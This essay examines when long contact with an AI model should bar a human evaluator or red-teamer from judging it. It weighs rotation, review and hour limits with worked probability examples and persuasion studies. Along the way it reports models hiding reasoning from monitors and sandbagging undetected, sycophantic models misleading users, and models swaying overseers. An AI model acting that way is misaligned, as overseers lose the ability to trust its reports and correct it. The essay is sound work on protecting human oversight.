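# When Prolonged Interaction With an AI Model Should Disqualify a Human Overseer

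## Who oversees models, and how long contact could compromise them

An evaluator at an AI company has spent four months testing one model. She has talked with it on most working days, tried to get it to help with things it should refuse, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and seen successive versions lose some faults and keep others. The company now asks her whether the model is safe to release. She knows it better than anyone else there, but she has also spent several hundred hours talking with the system she is judging, and it is good at changing people's minds.

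AI developers, and the outside organizations that test models for them, depend on human overseers. An overseer is anyone whose judgment decides or informs what an AI model may do. The term covers evaluators, who measure what a model can do and how it behaves; red-teamers, who deliberately try to draw harmful or faulty behavior out of it; and the managers who approve a release. An overseer's exposure is the amount and kind of direct interaction she has had with a model. The amount can be measured in hours, sessions or weeks. The kind matters because an afternoon of scripted test questions differs from an afternoon of open conversation. The question is when exposure should bar an overseer from judging a model, and whether milder precautions would protect her judgment with fewer drawbacks.

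### What evaluators and red-teamers do

Red-teaming is usually done in campaigns. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs one with outside experts. Staff choose the areas to test and recruit people who know them, such as experts in medicine, law or the politics of a region. They also decide whether testers get a version of the model with or without its safety measures, and write the instructions, which in exploratory work may let testers try whatever they like. Each tester uses a set form to record the prompt, the model's answer, the category of harm, a severity rating such as low, medium or high, and how she arrived at the rating. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found cases in which it unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and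 automated checks against this.

Testers use judgment when they rate severity and in much of the work before that. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. They concluded that testers partly construct what counts as harm through their choice of prompts, categories and measures. Those choices also affect testing after the campaign ends. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used a language model to generate more test prompts from the ones its red-teamers had written, then used the enlarged set for automated testing. If a tester has stopped noticing some kind of harm, tests based on her prompts will probably miss it too, even after she has left.

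Published figures on how long people work with a model mostly cover outside evaluators, and the periods are short. miclchen gathered them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked the result. METR, an independent evaluator, had an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days and spent three weeks on GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's red-teamers for GPT-4o had longer, with access to successive snapshots from early March to late June 2024, past the model's release in May. These are calendar periods, so they don't show how many hours any one person spent talking with the model, and scripts run much of the testing.

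Firms hire some red-teamers on full-time contracts of two months, or about 320 hours. Contractors and in-house staff who follow a model through many versions are much more likely to reach that level of exposure than outsiders with a week's access. In-house staff may also use the model for their own work. OpenAI makes new models available to staff as coding agents, programs that write and run code on request, after an initial period of restricted deployment, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An evaluator there could test a model in the morning and program with it all afternoon, so counting only her testing hours would miss half her contact with it.

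The verdict can affect whether a company uses a model and how strictly it guards it. OpenAI now runs alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within the limits people have set for it, and these can block any internal use of an Astra-class model. The company also rates each model's dangerous capabilities, and it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated its development more strictly and monitored its tool use constantly. A lower rating would presumably have led to weaker safeguards.

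No single evaluator settles such matters alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a practice in which companies assess risk in two stages and may then bring in third parties to confirm the findings or supply expertise they lack. An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, issued no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. One person's compromised judgment therefore matters most where nobody repeats her work, which is likely when she runs a long conversation by hand or decides that an odd answer is not worth pursuing.

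### Four ways contact could spoil a judgment

Months of testing should change what an evaluator believes about a model. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether by good reasons or bad, and an overseer can properly be persuaded by good reasons. Suppose an evaluator at first feared that the model would help someone make a pathogen and now believes that it would not. If several hundred varied attempts to get such help have failed, she has evidence for her new belief. If the model instead convinced her by explaining why its safeguards were sound, she may feel just as confident with much less evidence. That would be undue influence, a change in judgment that the available evidence does not justify, whether it comes from deception, attachment or habit.

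Researchers now treat the persuasion of overseers as a separate risk, but they do not agree on how large it is. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight experts for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, and the experts disagreed widely about how effective such persuasion would be.

The most obvious way contact could compromise evaluators is by changing their beliefs. They may come to believe that the model is harmless or means well, but their beliefs about the standard for judging it may also change. Someone who has come to think that a certain class of failure hardly matters can write a report in which every fact is correct but the conclusion is wrong, and a colleague who checks the facts will find no errors. A model that argues fluently and well for whatever answer it has given could shift an evaluator's views without intending to.

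Attachment is an emotional bond with a model, which may appear as distress at losing access, for example. It can form without changing what an evaluator believes about the model. An attached evaluator might describe the model's faults accurately but soften the wording, allow one more retest, or hesitate to recommend delaying or withdrawing it. Quizzing her on the facts would not reveal the problem, because her attachment has changed how much she wants a particular outcome.

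Overseers can also get used to warning signs, even if the model hasn't persuaded them of anything and they haven't bonded with it. Red-teamers see harmful output as part of their job, and what shocked them in the first week may look routine in the tenth. A fault that has persisted through five versions can come to seem like part of the model's character. OpenAI's monitoring system pages people when it detects possible misbehavior, and they can stop the work in progress. After enough false alarms, they may give the next one too little attention.

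The remaining route is reliance on the model's own account of itself. An evaluator might ask the model why it did something and record its answer as the explanation, have it summarize its own transcripts, or treat its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer) as a candid record. That last habit has become riskier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, and these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. They are evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often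 it would do so unprompted. Regardless of how often it would, an evaluator needs evidence about the model that does not depend on the model's description of itself.

These routes probably depend on time in different ways. One good conversation can change a belief, attachment and habituation presumably need repetition, and reliance may begin on the first day because asking the model is quicker than checking. Some routes can also make an overseer too strict. A red-teamer who has spent three months collecting a model's worst outputs may come to overrate the danger, which could lead to a wrong verdict that holds back a safe and useful model.

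### Disqualification and the alternatives to it

Disqualification means barring a person from a judgment because of her exposure to the model. The narrowest form covers a single verdict. The evaluator keeps testing and reports what she finds, but somebody else decides whether the model is safe enough. This resembles a judge's recusal from one case, and it still makes use of the evaluator's knowledge.

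A bar on overseeing one model goes further and moves the overseer to other work. Such a rule has to define what counts as the same model, which is difficult. The GPT-4o testers saw many snapshots from different stages of training, and a successor model may behave much like its predecessor. If every new version resets the count of contact time, an overseer could spend years talking to what is effectively the same model and never reach the limit.

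The widest bar removes her from the role, which is hard on her and expensive for her employer, because qualified people are becoming scarcer relative to the need. Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models grow more capable, testers need more knowledge to judge correctly how risky an output is. A strict rule would first remove the experts with the most hours with the model, who may be the hardest to replace.

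Four controls are less strict than this or work alongside it. Rotation moves people off a model, site or client after a set time, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The closest published practice is in Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, which advises teams to decide whether to switch testers' assignments between rounds. Microsoft's reasons for switching are diverse perspectives and creativity. Testers switch from one kind of harm to another, so they could change assignments every round and keep working on the same model. Microsoft also tells teams to allow time for people to learn their new assignment, which any form of rotation requires.

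Debriefing is a structured conversation after exposure, meant to correct beliefs, support the person or gather information. Those aims can conflict. A tester who has grown fond of a model may speak freely about it if she expects support, but not if she expects the conversation to decide whether she keeps her assignment.

Contact reporting comes from rules that require staff with security clearances to report specified contacts with foreign nationals. Part of it would be easy to apply to models, since a company could get the hours of contact at work from its own logs. The logs would not show that an evaluator also talks with the released version of the model at home every night, or that she has begun to ask its advice about her marriage. A useful duty to report would have to cover this kind of private use, and people would have to be willing to comply.

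In an independent review, the question goes to someone who has not interacted with the model or seen the first reviewer's conclusion. Both conditions matter, but ordinary practice makes them hard to meet. Microsoft recommends that red-teamers share a spreadsheet so they can get ideas from one another's examples and avoid duplicate work. This helps them find more faults, but by the end of a round few people on the team can still offer an opinion they formed separately. A fresh reviewer is also limited by having to rely on the exposed evaluator's record, including that evaluator's choice of which conversations to pursue.

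Any of these measures could turn out to be security theater, which makes people feel safer without lowering the risk. An example would be a form on which evaluators declare their hours with a model but which nobody reads. The test for each measure is whether it lowers the rate of wrong verdicts, and how much expense, delay and loss of expertise it causes.

That test is stricter than asking whether exposure does harm. Suppose a newcomer gets 12 verdicts in 100 wrong. For an evaluator with four months' experience of the model, that experience removes five of those errors and undue influence adds two, so she gets nine wrong. Replacing her with the newcomer would remove the influence but add three errors per hundred verdicts. If the influence had added eight errors instead, she would get 15 wrong and replacing her would help. Justifying rotation therefore requires evidence of what evaluators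 learn from contact with the model, as well as evidence that contact biases them.

Both quantities are hard to measure in the field, because people can seldom check afterwards whether a release decision was right. Even if a model caused no trouble, its users may just have been lucky. Most of the usable evidence has to come from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer, and from other professions that have worried about the same problem for longer.

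### What developers publish about their testers

When developers discuss the people who do this work, they focus mainly on welfare. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can make testers less productive or harm them psychologically, and they call for mental-health resources, fair compensation and informed consent. Outside OpenAI, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) complained in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* that far too little is known about the work, including its labor arrangements. *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats red-teamers' unmet mental-health needs as a workplace safety issue. These concerns are separate from whether the work alters testers' verdicts, since a tester in good mental health could still be wrong about the model.

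OpenAI's paper gives reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest as one reason for using outsiders, and it warns that testers with research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage from early access. It does not mention interests that develop through contact with the model.

No developer appears to have published a limit on the hours that an evaluator may spend with a model. Microsoft asks teams to consider how much time each red-teamer should dedicate, but gives no figure. The numbers in official documents are minimums. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and AEF-1, an evaluation standard from 2025, has a similar figure for substantially novel systems. These minimums are meant to stop developers from rushing evaluators, a fair concern given windows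 of three working days. But 20 business days is about 160 working hours, and a cap well below that would force a company to divide a thorough evaluation among several people, each of whom would know the model less well.

Developers have meanwhile spent heavily on a different threat to their staff's loyalty. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Both Ma and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) say the purpose is to keep out spies and prevent leaks. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider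 threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports calls for tighter control of employees' access to sensitive information after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of planting a listening device in a conference room.

Some of what these specialists know might also apply to AI models. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that the warning signs of manipulation include a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement to keep secrets. He said that by the time a security officer raises concerns, the target may be too emotionally invested to listen. O'Neill was talking about executives and human spies, but a manager who worries about an evaluator's attachment to a model could meet the same resistance. None of these reports, however, describes a counterintelligence job that covers influence by the company's own models.

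## What a rule based on hours of contact can achieve

A company that wanted to protect its evaluators' judgment could start with a rule that bars people from judging a model after they have spent a certain number of hours with it. Hours are easy to count, and the rule treats everyone alike, so no manager has to tell a colleague that she seems compromised. Whether the rule would prevent wrong verdicts depends on how the model's influence builds up, how common that influence is, and who replaces the people the rule removes.

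### The argument for a limit

The case for disqualifying people after long exposure needs five claims:

1. Contact with a model can change an overseer's judgment of it in ways the evidence does not justify.
2. The chance of this grows with the hours she spends.
3. She usually cannot tell that it has happened.
4. Her colleagues cannot tell either, at least not in time.
5. Someone with fewer hours would make fewer mistakes in her place.

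The claim that contact can distort a judgment is modest, because it doesn't specify how often this happens. Experiments have to settle that. It is less certain that the chance of distortion grows with hours of contact, since a belief can change in a single conversation. An evaluator who has learned to see through a model's charm may also be harder to fool in her fourth month than in her first.

The claim that an evaluator cannot tell whether a model has influenced her judgment has better support. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, states that the most dangerous and effective manipulation works without its targets fully realizing how or why their judgment is changing. Manipulation is only one kind of influence, and an evaluator may well notice that she has grown fond of a model. But a thought experiment in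 *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), by the philosopher Katia Vavova, suggests that she would struggle to establish that her judgment was unaffected.

In Vavova's example, a woman in a study watches a short video, then sees some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and goes home convinced that they do. The researchers then email her to explain that half the participants' videos contained hidden cues, which led everyone who saw them to read the data in a particular way. They won't say which half she was in. It would be a mistake for her to infer that she saw no cues because she found the data compelling, since the cues could have caused that impression. An evaluator makes the same mistake if she rereads the model's case for its own safeguards, finds it sound and concludes that nothing has swayed her.

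Vavova's principle is that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think she is mistaken. Vavova rejects the stricter demand that people have independent grounds for thinking they are *not* mistaken, because it leads to doubting everything. By Vavova's principle, the woman in the study had plenty of reason to worry, because there was a 50% chance that she had seen the cues. A log showing 600 hours gives comparable reason only if a large share of people with that many hours have come under undue influence, and nobody knows that share for evaluators.

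Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning that something influenced a belief gives a person reason to investigate the belief but does not justify giving it up. An evaluator who has had long contact with a model and shows no other sign of trouble is probably a gray case. Her hours of contact would then justify having someone check her work, but would not by themselves justify barring her.

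A company can do the most about the claim that colleagues cannot tell, since that depends partly on what evaluators have to write down. The claim that a replacement would do better is the most doubtful of the five, because the replacement would still have so much to learn.

### When a changed mind is learning

The strongest objection to a limit on hours of contact is that the overseer with the most hours usually also has the most evidence about the model. A rule that treated a change of mind as a sign of impaired judgment would remove overseers who changed their minds because of that evidence.

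American courts have dealt with a similar problem. A federal judge must step aside when his impartiality might reasonably be questioned, yet a judge who has sat through weeks of testimony has often formed a strong opinion of the defendant. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Liteky et al. v. United States* (1994), protesters who had vandalized a military base argued that their trial judge should have withdrawn, partly because he had shown impatience and hostility toward one of them at a trial eight years earlier. The Court disagreed, holding that opinions a judge forms from what happens in court disqualify him only if they show "deep-seated favoritism or antagonism that would make fair judgment impossible". Four justices accepted the outcome but thought the majority gave too much weight to where an opinion came from. They would have asked whether a fair-minded person could set it aside when deciding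 the case.

The comparison with judges gives only limited support for keeping experienced evaluators. A judge learns about a defendant in open court, where the other side can answer each piece of evidence and an appeals court can later read the transcript. An evaluator learns about a model partly by talking with it alone, and much of the information she gets comes from the model.

More evidence also helps less when the party under judgment selects it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideally rational user, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts undecided between two hypotheses, one of them true. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and the chatbot privately draws two pieces of data and reports on one. Each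 piece points toward the truth with probability 3/5. In some rounds the chatbot is sycophantic and gives whatever answer will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if the answer is false. In the rest, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false hypothesis. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of the rounds, and in half of conversations when it was sycophantic in every round. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but did not prevent it, because carefully selected truths could still mislead the user. Warning the user also helped, as she could then estimate the chatbot's sycophancy during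 the conversation. But when between 10% and 50% of rounds were sycophantic, she still reached that level of false confidence more often than with an impartial chatbot. A warned user did worse against selected truths than against a chatbot that could also lie, probably because selection is harder to detect.

Chandra and colleagues chose numbers they considered plausible instead of measuring them. An evaluator can also protect herself in a way the simulated user can't, by checking the model's behavior directly. If she tries an attack 300 times and records the results, she is collecting the data herself, although a model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual. If she asks the model why it refused, the model selects the information she gets. A log would record both activities as hours of contact, but 50 hours of listening to explanations may teach her much less than 50 hours of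 attacks.

A company could try to separate learning from undue influence by classifying what the model did to the evaluator. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, and manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. The company can more easily examine the evaluator's verdict and her reasons for it.

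One check is whether an evaluator can write down her reasons so that someone who has never interacted with the model can verify them. She would pass with "I tried 412 prompts in nine categories, here are the transcripts, and none produced a working method," but not with "It understands why this matters." The check would also expose some kinds of manipulation that don't use arguments. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists among its examples making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. An evaluator who dropped an objection because of such doubt would have little to write down.

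The check can wrongly flag a sound judgment or pass a misleading one. Experienced people often notice things they cannot yet explain, so an unexplained hunch need not be a sign of influence, and it may still be testable. If the evaluator predicts that the model will misbehave when a user mentions a deadline, a colleague can test this without understanding where the idea came from. Accurate reasons can still mislead if the evaluator has left out the conversations that went badly, just as selected truths misled the simulated user. The person checking therefore needs the complete logs as well as the evaluator's summary.

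Another check is to change the model's manner and see whether the evaluator's verdict changes. A colleague could have the transcripts rewritten in flat prose, without the jokes, apologies and thanks but with every action and factual statement intact, and mix them with transcripts from other models. If the evaluator rates a failure as minor in the original and serious in the rewritten version, the manner has affected her rating. Sometimes it should, since she may be testing for flattery. This check works better for attachment than for mistaken beliefs, because a false argument would remain in the rewritten version and could still mislead her.

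Some checks have to begin before the evaluator's contact with the model does. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) defended a principle called Reflection, on which a person should roughly treat her future self as an expert. Critics answered with cases like Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment and had good reason not to defer to what he would think while he heard it. Briggs (2009) narrows the principle in *Distorted Reflection*: a person should defer to her later self only if she is certain that she will update correctly on true evidence. No evaluator can be certain of that after 600 hours with a persuasive model. So she has reason to write down at the start which results would count as failures and how many of them should block a release. If her final verdict departs from those criteria, she has to name the finding that justified the change. She may well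 have one, since nobody can foresee everything that testing will turn up.

The direction in which an overseer's opinion moves is a poor guide to whether the model is eroding her judgment. Honest testing of a safe model should make her slightly more confident each week that it is safe, because each failed attack is weak evidence of safety, while one success would be strong evidence of danger. Her manager may mistake this slow drift for the model's influence. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains that a rational forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it, weighted by their probability. A high chance of a small fall in her estimate of the risk can therefore balance a low chance of a large rise.

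Augenblick and Rabin (2019) offer a more careful statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p that a person assigns to a claim, and her uncertainty is p(1 − p). If she updates correctly, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. An evaluator who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% and ends where she began has moved a great deal without becoming more certain. The equality holds only on average, so a company would need recorded probabilities from many evaluators or on many questions. The test would also miss one very persuasive conversation, because a single jump from 50% to 99% gives a movement of 0.24 and an equal fall in uncertainty, whether it was caused by good evidence or by persuasive speech.

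### Hours as a screening test

A limit on hours works like a medical screening test. It uses something easy to measure to flag people who may have a condition that is hard to measure, in this case undue influence. The base rate is the share of all overseers who are unduly influenced. The test's sensitivity is the share of those influenced overseers it flags, and a false positive is an overseer it flags whose judgment is not distorted. Lowering the limit from 400 hours to 200 would raise the sensitivity but also produce more false positives.

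The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, worked through this trade-off for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The US Department of Energy was using them to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than it believed polygraphs could be in practice. With the threshold set to catch most spies, 8 of the 10 fail the test, but so do 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. Someone who fails then has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. With the threshold set to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

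The Council called this an unacceptable choice and judged polygraphs too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that the department stopped using them for general screening of applicants and staff in October 2006.

The low base rate is the main reason for the poor result in this example. In another of the National Research Council's calculations, a somewhat less accurate test catches half of the people who lie. If the police use it on suspects who already have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If an agency uses the same test on staff of whom 1 in 1,000 is a threat, 0.4% of those who fail are threats.

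Undue influence among overseers is probably more common than espionage, but the case for a limit on contact hours depends heavily on how much more common. Suppose 100 overseers have 100 hours of exposure each and another 100 have 600. Assume, purely for illustration, that each hour carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of undue influence and that the influence lasts. About 10 people in the first group and 45 in the second would then be influenced. A 300-hour limit would bar the whole second group, removing 45 of the 55 influenced people but also 55 people who were not influenced. That might be worthwhile if replacements were easy to find. If the risk per hour were ten times lower, the limit would remove about the same share of influenced people, but it would bar 94 unaffected overseers to remove 6 influenced ones.

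Hours of contact are in one respect a cruder measure than a polygraph, which records a person's reaction, however unreliably. A log of hours records only exposure that may have impaired the overseer's judgment. If every member of a team has spent 600 hours with a model, a limit on hours cannot distinguish those who have lost their judgment from those who have not.

The harm an error does also depends on the job. The Council pointed out that turning away a nuclear physicist probably does more harm than turning away a baggage screener, because the physicist is harder to replace. Evaluators who know a model well are more like the physicist. The Council was equally worried about people who pass. It found that many officials believed passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion, although real spies have passed. A company might similarly stop checking anyone below its limit, even though 10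 of the 100 people with low exposure in the illustration are influenced.

The Council thought polygraph screening might deter some wrongdoing and prompt some confessions, even if it detects few spies. A limit on hours is less useful as a deterrent, because an evaluator cannot choose to stay uninfluenced the way a would-be spy can choose not to risk failing a test. The limit might discourage her from chatting unnecessarily with the model, or it might encourage her to do so on a private account where nobody counts her hours.

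If agencies did use polygraphs for screening, the Council wanted a failed test to lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to a personnel decision. In medicine, a doctor can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. There are better follow-ups for overseers, since a colleague can verify an evaluator's written reasons, repeat her main experiments and have her rate disguised transcripts. These checks aren't as good as a biopsy, but they test her judgment directly. It is therefore more sensible to use an hours threshold to decide whose verdicts get extra checking. If the threshold flags an evaluator whose judgment is sound, a reviewer spends a few days checking her work and the company keeps its expert.

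### How rotation changes the odds

Rotation spreads the hours among more people, so nobody accumulates many. In another example with hypothetical numbers, testing a model takes 600 hours, and each hour carries the same 0.001 chance of bringing the tester under lasting undue influence.

A single tester has a 0.999 probability of getting through one hour unaffected, so her probability of getting through all 600 hours unaffected is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.55. Her chance of being affected by the end is therefore about 0.45.

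If six testers instead do 100 hours each, each has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, of being affected. The chance that none of them is affected is 0.905⁶, which is again 0.55, because the team still spends 600 hours with the model. The chance that at least one tester is affected therefore remains 0.45. The expected number of affected testers, however, rises from 0.45 to 0.57. If a lone tester is affected at hour 200, no one else can be affected during her remaining 400 hours, whereas in a team other testers work those hours and may be affected too.

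What rotation does reduce is the chance that most of the team goes wrong together. If the testers fail independently, the number affected follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of four or more is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶, with p = 0.095,

which comes to about 0.001. A company that released a model only when at least four of the six judged it safe would rarely do so because of undue influence.

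This protection depends on all six testers judging the same question. If one tests for help with biological weapons, another for hacking and a third for deception, and nobody repeats their work, a majority vote cannot correct an affected tester's judgment. The chance that at least one part of the company's assessment comes from an affected tester is still 0.45. The company still gains something, because the expected number of hours that testers work after succumbing falls from about 149 to 29.

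But splitting the work among more testers increases the total time spent learning the model. If each newcomer needs 40 hours to learn it, a lone tester spends 40 of the 600 hours on this, while six testers spend 240, or two fifths of the testing time.

The results also depend on how the risk is spread over time and whether testers are affected independently of one another. In every row of the table, a single tester who does all 600 hours has a 0.45 chance of being affected.

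| How the risk behaves | Chance that at least one of six is affected | Expected number affected | Chance that four or more are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, testers independent | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Rises in proportion to hours already spent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| Falls entirely within the first 50 hours | 0.97 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| Constant, but the same argument sways all six or none | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

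Rotation works best if the hourly risk rises with the hours already spent, as it might if attachment grows slowly and then deepens. If the hourly risk is proportional to those hours, the accumulated risk grows with their square. A tester who stops at 100 hours does a sixth of the work but takes on only a thirty-sixth of the accumulated risk. When six testers share the work this way, even the chance that any of them is affected drops from 0.45 to 0.10.

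Rotation backfires if the risk comes early and then levels off, which could happen if people decide within days whether they trust a model and seldom revise the decision. Every new tester then has to go through the risky first 50 hours, and on average 2.7 of the six are affected. A majority vote still does somewhat better than a lone tester, with a 0.26 chance that four or more testers are affected, but there is a further 0.30 chance that exactly three are. A 300-hour limit would also be useless here, since it would replace testers who are past the risky period with new ones who still have to go through it.

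The figures in the last row apply if people hardly differ in what persuades them, and the uncertainty is about whether the model has an argument that works. All six testers talk with the same model, and it may well explain itself to each of them in the same way. The expected number affected stays at 0.57, but the testers now tend to be affected together, and the chance that at least four are affected is about 90 times what it was under independence. Real teams would probably fall somewhere between the two extremes, but even a small shared weakness can undo the benefit. If the model finds an argument that sways everyone in just one out of 50 campaigns, the chance that four or more testers are affected is at least 0.02, or 20 times the independent figure. Adding a seventh and an eighth tester would barely lower that chance because they would hear the argument too, whereas a reviewer who saw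 only records of what the model did, with its explanations removed, would not hear it.

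## Experiments on how far models change people's beliefs

The rotation examples assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of undue influence per hour, because nobody has measured the real figure for evaluators. Researchers have run related experiments on members of the public, measuring how far a conversation with a model moves their opinions, how long the change lasts, and whether more conversations add to it.

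### One conversation with a skilled persuader

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, spent a median of 14 minutes in a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated the position again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or a model. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

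The researchers offered the more skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and gave most of them time to prepare. They told the models to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier trials.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
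| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research in total, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| Models held to human speed and length | Instructions only | About 10 |
| Models without limits | Instructions only | About 13 |

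Of the participants who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with a person. Because an overseer often has to answer yes or no, switching sides is closer to changing a verdict than an average shift in belief is.

Forty-three of the debaters were coached with a tool that let them practice against the models and see what a model would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more checkable facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small and could have been due to chance.

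Restricting the models made much more difference. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the models wait about as long and write about as little as a debater, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and machine groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

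False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. An evaluator can look things up, which the participants had little reason to do, but at five minutes per claim she would need about three hours to check the 37 claims in one 14-minute conversation.

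A company could copy the restriction by capping the length and speed of a model's replies whenever an evaluator asks it to explain or defend itself. But the restricted models were still as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and an evaluator who needs to read a model's full reasoning cannot do so 50 words at a time. Choosing evaluators from a group that resists persuasion looks no more promising, because the models were clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

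In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated their policy positions again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. The low figure is also limited reassurance for evaluators, who normally give their verdicts within days or weeks of their last conversation with the model.

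### Eight weeks of covert argument

A single conversation is a poor substitute for an evaluator's four months of interaction with a model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer by giving 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers instructed some participants' chatbots to argue covertly against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This continued for eight weeks, and the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

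Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views are spread), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers asked about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

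This result is weak evidence that long contact is safe for an AI company's evaluators, because participants seldom encountered the covert arguments. Only 60% of the participants assigned to them had a conversation in which basic income came up. Those whose chatbot argued in favor averaged 3.0 such conversations in eight weeks, and those whose chatbot argued against averaged 1.8. After five weeks only a third of participants had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the platform to prompt more of these conversations.

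A red-teamer, by contrast, gives the model many chances to persuade her, because her job is to examine its conduct. She asks it to justify its refusals and disputes its excuses. If her assignment is to find out how persuasive it is, she may ask it to try to change her mind every day.

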